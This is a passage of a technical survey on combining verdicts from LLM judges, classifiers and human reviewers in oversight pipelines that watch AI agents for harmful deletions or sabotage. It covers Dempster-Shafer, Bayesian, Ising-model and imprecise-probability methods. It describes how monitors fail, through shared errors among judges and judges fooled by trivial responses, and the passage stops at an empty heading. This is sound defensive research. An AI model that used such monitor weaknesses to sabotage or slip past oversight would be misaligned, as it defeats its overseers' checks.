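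On the human side, CRiDiT counts the answers the user accepts and rejects and converts the counts to an opinion in subjective logic. It forms a second opinion from the user's ratings, gives it much less weight, and combines the two using the formula for cumulative fusion. That formula is suited to independent observations, but a person probably rates an answer and decides whether to accept it on the same basis.

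Fifteen people each took part in one session on a hiring, financial or legal task, which produced 144 recorded steps. The estimates differed by more than the threshold on 103 of these steps. Human trust did not change after 16 of 25 events that lowered the technical score. When the system only displayed a warning about excessive trust, the user's trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps.

These sessions cannot show whether PCR5 measures trustworthiness well. A human observer chose each piece of technical evidence, decided whether it was favorable and rated its severity, all before the chatbot had answered. If a participant noticed a flaw that the observer had not entered, the technical score did not change. Ding and colleagues chose the base masses by hand during a pilot and did not test other values. They also did not determine whether PCR5 responds better to conflicting evidence than a simple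 weighted sum, though they note that the existing logs are enough to compare the two methods.

The sessions do expose design faults. The initial score of 0.925 was the underlying model's result on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, while the participants' initial trust averaged 0.658. CRiDiT therefore diagnosed too little trust in all 15 sessions before anyone had used the chatbot. When users trusted the chatbot too much, corrections narrowed the gap on all six occasions, while added explanations narrowed it on only one of four. But the observer entered corrections as favorable evidence, so they raised the technical score by design. Ding and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell from a difference between two scores which is wrong, and that a future version should compare the underlying evidence.

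### Learning which source to believe

*Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses past cases as well as the masses to resolve contradictions, whereas a rule that treats all sources alike can use only the masses. The method groups past cases by the pattern of the sources' readings. In the cases that Dempster's rule got wrong, it credits the source closest to the truth and penalizes each source according to how much the result changes without it. This produces a set of weights for each group.

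For a new case, the method blends a version of the Dubois–Prade rule with a weighted average of the sources. The Dubois–Prade part has more influence as conflict grows, but the average always makes up at least 37 percent of the blend.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 16 public classification datasets, with three decision trees as sources. They averaged the F1 score over the classes in each dataset. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases found.

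| Method | Mean F1 (percent) |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 85.8 |
| Murphy | 77.7 |
| Dubois–Prade | 76.2 |
| Dempster | 76.0 |
| Yager | 74.9 |

The four older rules scored within three points of each other, so how they treated conflict made little difference on average on these datasets. The new method still scored 83.0 without its learned weights. It also scored 83.0 with only its Dubois–Prade part, almost seven points more than the ordinary Dubois–Prade rule. The weighting therefore accounts for only a small part of the new method's lead over the older rules, and the tests do not show what produced the rest.

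The new method's lead also shrank, to 78.4 against 77.9 for its nearest competitor, when Li and colleagues replaced the three trees with seven different kinds of model. That setup is closer to an oversight pipeline with varied checks. Learning the weights requires past cases with known outcomes, including enough failures of each type, and the results were less stable on small datasets. A pipeline may have thousands of labeled routine actions but only a handful of confirmed cases of sabotage, too few to learn which judge to believe when they disagree about possible sabotage.

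## Bayesian combination and judges that share errors

Bayesian methods also use past cases, but only to estimate a likelihood ratio for each signal. They need no separate rule for conflicting mass, because some signals raise the probability of harm and others lower it. When judges make the same mistakes, however, multiplying their likelihood ratios counts the same evidence several times.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

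Suppose 1 percent of an agent's proposed deletions are harmful. Labeled past cases show that the LLM judge flags 80 percent of harmful deletions and 5 percent of safe ones. The classifier flags 60 and 10 percent, respectively, and the engineer rejects 70 and 5 percent. The judge flags the backup deletion, but the classifier does not flag it and the engineer does not reject it.

| Signal | Probability if harmful | Probability if safe | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm so far |
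|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1.0% |
| Judge flags | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 13.9% |
| Classifier passes | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 6.7% |
| Engineer approves | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 2.2% |

Each step multiplies the odds of harm by the signal's likelihood ratio, so the order of the signals doesn't affect the result. Although two of the three signals are reassuring and would win a majority vote, the deletion is still more than twice as likely to be harmful as the average one.

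Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, write the rule in terms of two measured rates for each judge. If α is the share of harmful actions that a judge flags and β is the share of safe actions that it passes, then

- an alarm multiplies the odds of harm by α / (1 − β), and
- an all-clear multiplies them by (1 − α) / β.

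In the example, the judge's alarm multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by 16, while its all-clear divides them by only about 5. A missing verdict also raises the odds if the judge fails to return a verdict more often on harmful actions than on safe ones. The calculation is exact if the judges' errors are independent among harmful actions and also among safe ones.

### Pooling probabilities

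Often nobody has measured these rates, and each source simply reports a probability. Statisticians call a formula that merges such reports an opinion pool. The linear pool is a weighted average:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

The logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities of each single possibility x, with the weights as exponents, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ

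In both pools, the weights add up to 1. If one judge puts the probability of harm at 0.9 and another at 0.2, equal weights give 0.55 in the linear pool and 0.60 in the logarithmic pool.

In the logarithmic pool, a zero from any judge makes the pooled probability zero, however sure the other judges are. If the second judge reports 0 instead of 0.2, the logarithmic pool puts the probability of harm at 0, while the linear pool puts it at 0.45. In Zadeh's example with two judges, the logarithmic pool would make sabotage certain, as Dempster's rule does, while the linear pool would leave it at 1 percent.

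Neither pool lets independent sources reinforce each other. If two judges both report 0.3, the pooled value is 0.3, even if they used unrelated evidence. Multiplying their odds doesn't fix this, because it counts any prior they share twice. Suppose 10 percent of actions are harmful and both judges start from that figure. A report of 0.3 then means that each judge found evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. Applying both ratios to the 10 percent prior gives a 62 percent probability of harm. Multiplying the reported odds gives 16 percent, which is lower than either judge's report. The correct calculation divides each judge's odds by the prior odds to recover the likelihood ratios, then applies both ratios to the prior once. This requires knowing what prior each judge used.

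No pooling formula suits every case, because two attractive requirements generally conflict. Genest and Zidek's survey *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) sets out both. The first is that the pooled probability of an event should depend only on the probabilities the sources give to that event. With three or more possibilities, only linear pools meet this requirement while also respecting unanimous opinions. The second is that the result should be the same whether the sources update on new shared evidence before or after pooling. Logarithmic pools meet this requirement, but linear pools with more than one contributing source do not.

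The second failure occurs, for example, when the judges are at 0.9 and 0.2 and a test result arrives with a likelihood ratio of 4. Updating the linear pool's 0.55 gives 0.83, but updating each judge and then averaging gives 0.74. The logarithmic pool gives 0.86 in either order.

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List argue that logarithmic pooling suits opinions based on shared information and multiplicative pooling suits opinions based on private information. Linear pooling, in their view, can be justified as a fair procedure that gives everyone a say, but not on epistemic grounds. A pipeline usually contains both shared and private information. Two LLM judges that read the same record share their information, while a test that inspects the servers adds information the record lacks.

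Linear pools can still work well if the weights reflect past performance. Structured expert judgment, a method from decision analysis associated with Roger Cooke, tests experts on questions with known answers and weights them accordingly. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) applies a version of it to language models that answer multiple-choice questions, using 20 percent of the questions in each subject to set the weights. A model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers, which a few confident mistakes can lower sharply. A model with a mean of 0.8 counts twice as much as one with a mean of 0.4.

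With seven models of varying strength, the weighted pool answered 94.3 percent of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 92.1 percent for equal weights and 93.5 percent for the best single model. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it scored 87.8 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for equal weights and 88.0 percent for the best single model. Its main advantage there was that it gave a wrong answer with more than 70 percent confidence on 1.8 percent of questions, compared with 3.3 percent for the best single model. With three strong models of similar quality, the weights made little difference on MMLU.

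### Ignorance as a spread of probabilities

Advocates of belief functions object that a probability of 0.5 looks the same whether it rests on no evidence or a great deal. Bayesians reply that they can represent the difference with a second-order distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of an unknown rate. For the share of deletions that are harmful, the usual choice is a Beta(a, b) distribution. Its mean is a / (a + b), and each harmful case adds 1 to a while each safe case adds 1 to b.

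Under Beta(1, 1), every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, while Beta(100, 100) puts almost all its weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Both have a mean of 0.5, but after ten safe deletions in a row the first mean falls to 1/12 (8 percent) and the second only to 100/210 (48 percent). Opinions in subjective logic are the same distributions in another notation. With W = 2 and a base rate of 0.5, the vacuous opinion is Beta(1, 1), and Beta(100, 100) is the opinion formed from 99 observations on each side.

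Probability can therefore express ignorance. Both distributions still give a 50 percent probability for the next deletion, so a pipeline that must decide immediately would treat them the same way.

Second-order distributions also limit the influence of judges with short track records. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) gives each judge's accuracy a Beta(1, 1) prior and updates it on labeled cases. If a judge was right on c of n cases, its verdict multiplies the odds by (c + 1) / (n − c + 1). A judge who was right on 3 of 4 cases gets a factor of 2, and one who was right on 300 of 400 gets almost 3, the factor for a known accuracy of 75 percent. An untested judge gets a factor of 1 and has no effect, like a vacuous mass function under Dempster's rule.

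The reply leaves open which prior to start from. Beta(1, 1) treats every harm rate as equally likely, so it gives only a 1 percent chance that fewer than 1 in 100 deletions are harmful, which most developers would consider far too low. The table compares Beta(1, 1) with Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common default, and with Beta(0.02, 1.98), whose parameters also sum to 2 but whose mean harm rate is 1 percent.

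| Prior | After 10 safe deletions | After 1,000 safe deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 8.3% | 0.100% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 4.5% | 0.050% |
| Beta(0.02, 1.98) | 0.17% | 0.002% |

The highest estimate here remains 50 times the lowest, although more data usually makes the prior matter less. With no harmful cases on record, the numerator comes entirely from the prior. A single harmful case would reduce the ratio to about 2. The choice of prior therefore matters most for serious sabotage, where records may well contain no confirmed cases.

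### Disagreement as evidence of a fault

Suppose two judges are each 90 percent accurate on both harmful and safe actions, and one reports harm while the other does not. Their likelihood ratios, 9 and 1/9, cancel, so the probability of harm returns to its prior value.

The disagreement does carry information about the judges. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of being broken, in which case it answers at random. The chance that at least one is broken is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent. Two working judges disagree when exactly one of them errs, which has a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent. If at least one is broken, they disagree half the time. Bayes' rule then gives

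(0.0975 × 0.5) / (0.0975 × 0.5 + 0.9025 × 0.18) = 0.23

One disagreement raises the chance of a fault from 9.75 to 23 percent, while an agreement would lower it to about 6 percent. If faults persist from one action to the next, a second disagreement in a row raises it to 45 percent and a third to 70 percent. A pipeline could use the chance of a fault to trigger tests of its judges, even though the probability of harm has not changed.

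If one judge is more likely to be broken than the other, their conflicting verdicts no longer cancel. When the chances of being broken are 5 and 30 percent, the judges' overall accuracies fall to 88 and 78 percent, and a disagreement favors the more dependable judge's verdict by about 2 to 1.

Allowing for faults also removes the veto. If a judge never errs when it works, and we ignore the chance of a fault, its verdict of "safe" rules out harm completely. If we allow a 5 percent chance that it is answering at random, it is wrong 2.5 percent of the time, so its verdict divides the odds of harm by 39 and other evidence can still outweigh it. Discounting has the same effect for mass functions.

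### Learning reliability without true labels

These calculations need each judge's accuracy, which normally comes from cases with known answers. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 that it can also be estimated from the pattern of agreement among judges. Their method estimates each item's true label by a weighted vote, re-estimates each judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with those labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The full model gives each judge a separate rate for every kind of error, while the simpler "one-coin" version gives each judge a single accuracy.

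Three judges show why this is possible. If judges i and j have accuracies pᵢ and pⱼ and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate Aᵢⱼ therefore satisfies

2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of items, 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and 2 and 3 on 62 percent. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64, where p₁ is judge 1's accuracy, so judge 1 is 90 percent accurate. The same steps give 80 percent for judge 2 and 70 percent for judge 3. Accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 percent would produce the same agreement rates, so the method requires assuming that the judges are mostly better than chance.

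The calculation fails when judges share errors. Suppose judge 1 is 90 percent accurate, and judges 2 and 3 are copies of one model that is 70 percent accurate. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with judge 1 on 66 percent of items. The formula estimates that the copies are 100 percent accurate and judge 1 only 66 percent, because it treats the copies' agreement as evidence that both are accurate.

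*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested 13 agents built on five base models on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, the largest group, six agents built on Llama 3.2, was also the least accurate, with scores between 43 and 49 percent. Four agents built on Qwen 2.5 scored 76 to 83 percent. Standard methods still ranked the Llama group as the most reliable and did worse than a majority vote.

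Berti-Equille's remedy gives each member of a group of k similar agents a weight of 1/k, so the group counts as about one vote. Agents can be grouped by their recorded base model or by how often they give the same answer. Grouping them by shared mistakes is also possible, but it fails when the dependent group is the majority, because the method then treats that group's answers as true and its mistakes as correct.

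Compared with a majority vote, the weights raised accuracy from 62.4 to 71.6 percent on 160 MMLU questions and from 67.4 to 70.7 percent on 10,000 questions. In 2,852 smaller pools drawn from four benchmarks, they raised accuracy when the largest group was weaker than the other agents and lowered it when that group was the strongest. No statistic that Berti-Equille tried could distinguish the two situations without labels. On three of the four benchmarks, picking the agent that did best on 20 labeled questions beat every combination method tested.

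### What disagreement proves without a model

Some conclusions hold no matter how the judges' errors are related. Suppose two judges disagree on 40 of 100 yes-or-no items. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of those 40 items, so together they make at least 40 errors, and at least one of them makes 20 or more. Their average accuracy therefore cannot exceed 80 percent. Their agreement on the other 60 items does not guarantee any correct answers, since both could be wrong on all of them.

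*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a general method on this asymmetry. The method lists every combination of scores that is arithmetically consistent with the judges' answers. In one example, GPT-4 compared 25 pairs of chatbot responses and declared 3 of them ties. If 8 pairs really were ties, GPT-4 was right about at most 3 of those 8. The true number of ties is unknown, so the method checks all 351 ways the 25 correct answers could divide among "first is better", "second is better" and "tie". It raises an alarm if, in every case, at least one judge falls below a chosen standard.

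The result does not show which judge is failing, but outside knowledge sometimes can. Suppose one judge flags 2 of the 100 items as harmful and the other flags the same 2 and 40 more. If the developers know that at most 5 items are harmful, the second judge has raised at least 37 false alarms. All such bounds assume that each item has a correct answer, which may not be true for questions of taste or vaguely worded policies.

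### Modeling the errors that judges share

Recent methods try to keep the convenience of unlabeled data while allowing for dependence. Balasubramanian and colleagues use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighboring atoms in a magnet influence each other. Let Jᵢ be 1 if judge i flags an action and 0 if it does not. For each true label y, harmful or safe, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

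exp(sum over i of hᵢ Jᵢ + sum over pairs i, j of Wᵢⱼ Jᵢ Jⱼ)

The number hᵢ measures how readily judge i raises an alarm. The coupling Wᵢⱼ is positive if judges i and j tend to raise alarms together, and negative if one tends not to raise an alarm when the other does. Both can take different values for harmful and safe actions. If the couplings are the same for both kinds of action, they cancel from the likelihood ratio and the best rule is again a weighted vote, though estimating its weights correctly still requires modeling the dependence between judges. If the couplings differ, the best rule also gives a weight to each pair of judges that raise an alarm together.

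Agreement between pairs of judges can be informative even when no single vote is. In an extreme case, every judge on a large panel flags half of all harmful actions and half of all safe ones, so adding judges does not help a method that assumes independence. But if the judges vote independently on safe actions and follow each other on harmful ones, an even split indicates that an action is safe and a lopsided vote indicates harm, even if most of the judges voted "safe". Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the correct rule's error rate falls to zero as such a panel grows. They also construct a version in which every judge is better than chance, yet the independence-based rule still errs on a fixed share of cases however large the panel.

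In their three-judge example, the correct probability of label 1 given one set of votes is 3.8 percent, but assuming the judges are independent gives 96.8 percent, even with the correct individual rates for each judge. The example is contrived, since two of the three judges vote for label 1 more often when it is false than when it is true.

The tests on real data used six models as judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. The methods were given only the votes, not the correct answers. The table gives the percentage of items that each method classified correctly.

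| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, different couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80 | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| Toxicity | 69 | 72 | 77 | 79 |
| Summaries | 60 | 61 | 64 | 68 |

In later results with a larger panel, Balasubramanian and colleagues report gains of 6 to 10 points over the weighted vote. They also found that, for toxicity, the average coupling was 0.44 to 0.57 between models from the same company and 0.30 between models from different companies. The gap was much smaller for relevance, and for summaries two DeepSeek models were slightly less coupled than models from different companies. Choosing judges from several developers therefore reduces shared errors on some tasks but does not remove them.

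The number of couplings grows quickly with the number of judges. Six judges form 15 pairs and ten form 45, and each pair has a separate coupling for each label. The experiments used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabeled items to estimate the couplings.

CARE, the method that Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, propose, explains dependence by hidden factors instead. One factor is the true quality of a response. The others, such as a preference for long answers, influence several judges without reflecting quality. The method has three main steps:

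1. From the judges' scores on many items, calculate the inverse of the covariance matrix, which shows which judges remain linked once the other judges' scores are known.
2. Split this matrix into a part with few entries, for direct links between particular judges, and a part that a handful of hidden factors can explain.
3. Take the strongest factor as quality and score each item on it.

A second version uses the direct links to sort the judges into three roughly independent groups. It then compares the groups much as the three-judge calculation compares judges.

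Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets, with between 11 and 20 small open models as judges. It had the lowest error on all six tasks that required a numerical score. It reduced error by up to 26.8 percent compared with a majority vote, and by up to 33 percent compared with a simple average. On the six tasks with two possible answers, one of CARE's two versions came first on five. But the two versions differed by up to 15 percentage points, and without labels nobody would know which to use.

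In the same tests, Dawid–Skene models again performed unevenly with LLM judges. On two tasks that asked which of two responses was better or safer, the Dawid–Skene model was right 55 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a majority vote. On toxic comments, it beat the majority vote by 4 points.

CARE also resisted some attempts to fool the judges. When a response consisted only of the words "Thought process:", a majority vote accepted it as correct in 67 percent of cases, and CARE accepted it in none. When the response was the single word "Solution", majority vote accepted it in 56 percent of cases and CARE in 37 percent. The third step is the weak point, because if the judges share a bias that affects their scores more than quality does, CARE will treat the bias as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice made in this step against a small set of items that humans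 have rated.

### Keeping or dropping weak judges

In theory, an extra judge can never make an ideal Bayesian prediction worse, and it helps unless it adds no new information. A judge that is right 30 percent of the time is as useful as one that is right 70 percent of the time, because the calculation reverses its verdicts.

Real panels fell short of this ideal in Li's tests. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers, each with one objectively correct answer, Li combined 38 judges as if they were independent. The panel picked the correct answer in 74 percent of pairs. Its average log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, was 1.22, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by always answering "50 percent". Keeping only the three most accurate judges raised accuracy to 80 percent and lowered the loss to 0.50.

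Li then calibrated the results, using labeled cases to learn a curve that converts each raw probability into a more realistic one. This reversed the ranking, with the full panel now having a lower loss than the five best judges on all four benchmarks, for example 0.016 against 0.019 on JudgeBench. It also beat the ten best judges on three of them. Li concludes that developers with labeled data should usually calibrate the whole panel instead of pruning it.

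However, the calibrated losses are suspiciously low. A loss of 0.016 corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 98 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a panel that was right in 74 percent of pairs. A calibration curve only rescales the panel's score and cannot add information about individual pairs. Most likely, the correct answer has the same label in almost every pair, so the curve can approach a perfect score by raising every probability. This explanation also fits Li's finding that a model trained on the judges' votes reached the lowest loss the setup allowed on all four benchmarks. Li attributes that result to memorizing the training cases, but memorization would not help on the separate test cases. These tests therefore give little support to the theoretical case for keeping weak judges, although they don't undermine it.

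### Uncertainty about the judges themselves

Developers also use judges to compare whole systems, for instance to find which of several agents takes the fewest harmful actions. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask in *LLMs Judging LLMs* when a ranking based only on judges' scores can be trusted.

An imperfect judge that either passes or fails each answer can still rank systems correctly. Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of good answers and 30 percent of bad ones. A system with 60 percent good answers gets a pass rate of 66 percent, and one with 50 percent good answers gets 60 percent. The ranking is correct even if nobody knows the judge's error rates, provided they are the same for both systems and the judge is better than chance. If the judge is biased toward the weaker system's style and passes half of that system's bad answers, the system's pass rate rises to 70 percent and the ranking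 reverses.

When a judge uses three or more score levels, its scores may not determine how the systems rank, even if its error rates are constant. Vossler and colleagues prove that different assumptions about how the judge confuses the levels can fit the same scores but rank the systems in opposite orders. Collecting more answers does not help, because the uncertainty is about the judge's errors rather than the sample.

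They therefore place prior distributions on each judge's error rates and on how much those rates vary between systems. Varying these priors shows how much a ranking depends on them. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rankings barely changed when the priors allowed error rates to vary widely between systems. For MMLU-Pro, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77.

The method also produces a 95 percent interval for each system's rank. Vossler and colleagues checked how often these intervals contained the true rank in a test with 19 models and two deliberately weak judges. They compared the intervals with those from the bootstrap, a standard technique that measures only sampling error.

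| Benchmark | With uncertainty about judges | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 89% | 56% |
| MMLU-Pro | 100% | 47% |
| Omni-MATH | 74% | 37% |

The wider intervals' coverage came much closer to the nominal 95 percent on all three benchmarks, but it was still well short on Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The systems' scores on that benchmark were close together. It used three score levels, and the ranks treated as true came from LLM judges that had seen reference solutions.

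## Imprecise probability: reasoning with a set of distributions

A Bayesian who does not know a judge's error rates has to choose a prior distribution for them, and different priors can lead to different answers. Imprecise probability avoids that choice by keeping every distribution the evidence allows. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a collection a credal set. An event's lower probability is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest.

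The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee. Each member has a precise opinion, and the whole committee represents one state of belief. When evidence arrives, every member applies Bayes' rule, and their updated opinions form the new set.

Suppose the developers know only that between 1 and 5 percent of an agent's deletions are harmful. The table shows how the three signals from the earlier Bayesian example change both ends of this range.

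| Signal | Likelihood ratio | Lower probability of harm | Upper probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Judge flags | 16 | 13.9% | 45.7% |
| Classifier passes | 0.44 | 6.7% | 27.2% |
| Engineer approves | 0.32 | 2.2% | 10.6% |

If the pipeline blocks any deletion whose probability of harm is above 5 percent, the signals are not enough to decide this case, because the outcome depends on the prior. The earlier calculation, which used a single prior of 1 percent, did not show this.

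A credal set can also leave the dependence between sources open. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both miss 1 percent. If nobody knows how the errors are related, the only limits on the probability that events X and Y both occur are

max(0, P(X) + P(Y) − 1) ≤ P(X and Y) ≤ min(P(X), P(Y))

The two monitors together may therefore miss from 0 to 10 percent. Adding a third monitor with the same miss rate leaves the range unchanged, because all three might miss the same actions.

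A pipeline has to store the whole set of distributions, because the lower and upper probabilities do not determine the result of an update. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* makes this point. To illustrate it with the edit to the backup script, the two sets below each contain three distributions over benign, bug and sabotage. In both sets, every explanation has a lower probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.5.

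| | Distributions (benign, bug, sabotage) | Sabotage after ruling out benign |
|---|---|---|
| First set | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| Second set | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.38 to 0.71 |

### The three prisoners

A single belief function also defines a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least its belief. Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, update this set member by member. If B is the event that someone has learned, and belief in B was above zero, the new bounds for A are

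Bel(A | B) = Bel(A and B) / [Bel(A and B) + Pl(not-A and B)]

Pl(A | B) = Pl(A and B) / [Pl(A and B) + Bel(not-A and B)]

Dempster's rule treats the news that B is true as a second source with all its mass on B. The new plausibility of A is then Pl(A and B) / Pl(B), which can differ considerably from the highest probability of A found by conditioning each distribution in the set on B.

Fagin and Halpern compare the two methods on a version of the three-prisoners problem. A fair lottery has picked one of the prisoners a, b and c for a pardon, and the other two will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will be executed, and the jailer truthfully names b.

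If c has the pardon, the jailer has to name b. If a has it, the jailer can name either b or c. Let α be the probability that the jailer names b in that case. The probability that a has the pardon is then

(α/3) / (α/3 + 1/3) = α / (1 + α)

This probability is 1/3 if the jailer chooses at random, 0 if the jailer names c whenever possible, and 1/2 if the jailer names b whenever possible. Updating every member of the credal set therefore gives a range from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, as if α were known to be 1.

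No single habit of the jailer's could make prisoner a's probability of a pardon 1/2 after both possible answers. Grünwald and Halpern point out that a jailer who names b whenever possible names c only when b has the pardon, so if a hears "c", a's execution is certain. Dempster's rule nevertheless gives 1/2 after either answer, so the probability rises from 1/3 whatever the jailer says, which is what Pearl objected to. The credal range is also the same after either answer, but it includes the original 1/3.

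The two methods can also disagree about sabotage. Suppose the evidence about the script edit assigns 0.2 to sabotage, 0.2 to a bug and 0.6 to {benign, bug}, and a reviewer then establishes that the edit is not benign. Dempster's rule moves the 0.6 to a bug and leaves sabotage at 0.2. Updating the credal set gives sabotage a range of 0.2 to 0.5. The upper figure applies if all of the 0.6 belonged to benign, because ruling out benign then leaves sabotage and a bug equally probable.

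The right answer depends on what the 0.6 means. If it is the chance that a witness reliably excluded sabotage, then a bug is the only explanation left when the witness is reliable, and Dempster's rule correctly moves the mass there. If it is a probability that nobody knows how to divide between benign and bug, the range is right. Fagin and Halpern intend their method for belief functions that represent partly known probabilities rather than evidence.

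### Learning from counts

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model builds a credal set from a record of past cases. For a question with two outcomes, it starts from every Beta prior whose two parameters add up to a constant s. If r out of n checks approved, the probability that the next one will approve lies between

r / (n + s) and (r + s) / (n + s)

The table uses s = 2.

| Approvals | Lower probability | Upper probability |
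|---|---|---|
| No checks yet | 0 | 1 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.784 | 0.804 |

The width of the interval, s / (n + s), depends only on the number of checks, n, and a constant, s, that the analyst chooses. With s = 1, eight approvals in ten checks give an interval of 0.727 to 0.818.

For two outcomes, the bounds match belief and plausibility in subjective logic when s equals the constant W.

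The model is useful for rare harms. After 1,000 safe deletions and no harmful ones, it gives a probability between 0 and 0.2 percent that the next deletion is harmful. This range includes the estimates from the three Beta priors compared earlier, which ran from 0.002 to 0.1 percent. Until the first harmful case, the lower bound stays at 0 and the data only limit how high the risk could be.

These bounds reflect only the choice of prior, so they can exclude long-run rates that could have produced the data. A true approval rate of 0.5, for example, is well outside the interval from 0.667 to 0.833, but it would still produce eight or more approvals in ten checks about 5 percent of the time.

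### Judges whose intervals do not overlap

Suppose one judge puts the probability that an action is harmful between 0.05 and 0.2, and another puts it between 0.6 and 0.8. A pipeline can combine these intervals in several ways.

| Method | Probability of harm | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | None | Both intervals contain the right value |
| Union | 0.05 to 0.2, or 0.6 to 0.8 | At least one interval contains it |
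| Convex hull | 0.05 to 0.8 | Any weighted average of the judges' values may also be right |
| Average of the endpoints | 0.325 to 0.5 | The judges deserve equal weight |
| Bayes' rule with a shared 10 percent prior | 0.42 to 0.90 | The judges started from this prior and used independent evidence |

If both judges are estimating the same probability from the same evidence, the empty intersection proves that at least one interval is wrong, but not which one. If they saw different evidence, both may have reasoned correctly, and the pipeline should combine the evidence instead of the intervals. The last row does this, counting the shared prior only once. Its upper end is higher than either judge's because even the first judge's 0.2 is above the prior of 0.1, which makes it evidence of harm.

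The convex hull, the smallest set that contains both intervals and everything between them, includes values such as 0.4 that both judges reject. It can also introduce dependence that neither judge believes exists. Suppose both judges consider two actions independent, but one gives each action a 1/3 probability of harm and the other gives each 2/3. The average of their distributions gives a 5/18 probability that both actions are harmful. The average probability of harm for each action alone is 1/2, so the joint probability would be 1/4 if the actions were independent. Levi nevertheless argued that credal sets should be convex.

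As with Yager's rule, the combined result does not show whether the uncertainty comes from conflict or from a lack of evidence, so a pipeline that must distinguish the two has to keep the separate intervals.

### Starting from complete ignorance

If the prior probability of harm can be anything from 0 to 1, ordinary evidence does not narrow the range. An alarm with likelihood ratio L changes a prior p to

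Lp / (1 + (L − 1)p)

This is 0 when p is 0, 1 when p is 1, and takes every value in between as p varies. This problem, called belief inertia, persists for any finite number of imperfect alarms. Dempster's rule avoids it because combining the alarm's masses with a vacuous mass function leaves them unchanged.

Walley accepted that vacuous priors lead to vacuous conclusions and recommended priors that are only nearly vacuous. With a prior range of 0.001 to 0.999, three independent alarms, each with a likelihood ratio of 16, raise the lower probability of harm to 0.016, then 0.20, then 0.80. How fast it rises depends heavily on the starting value. From 0.000001, the same three alarms would raise it only to 0.004.

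The imprecise Dirichlet model learns from data even though its first prediction ranges from 0 to 1. It varies the prior mean but fixes s, so every prior in the set gives new data the same weight. A completely vacuous set would also include priors that are already certain of the long-run rate, and data would not change those.

Another proposal discards members of the set that assigned the observed evidence a very low probability. The judge in the earlier example flags 80 percent of harmful actions and 5 percent of safe ones, so a member with a prior probability of harm p assigns an alarm the probability 0.05 + 0.75p. If the pipeline drops every member that assigned the alarm less than a tenth of the highest such probability, only priors of 0.04 or more survive, and the updated range is 0.4 to 1. This restores learning but can exclude the correct answer. If 1 percent of actions are harmful,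 the correct probability of harm after one alarm is 0.139, which is outside the range.

Philosophers disagree about how widespread inertia is. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that it is a general problem for views that include every distribution compatible with the evidence in the credal set. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise beliefs does not have it. In practice, someone has to give a pipeline at least a rough base rate of harm before the signals can narrow it.

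### Evidence that widens the estimate

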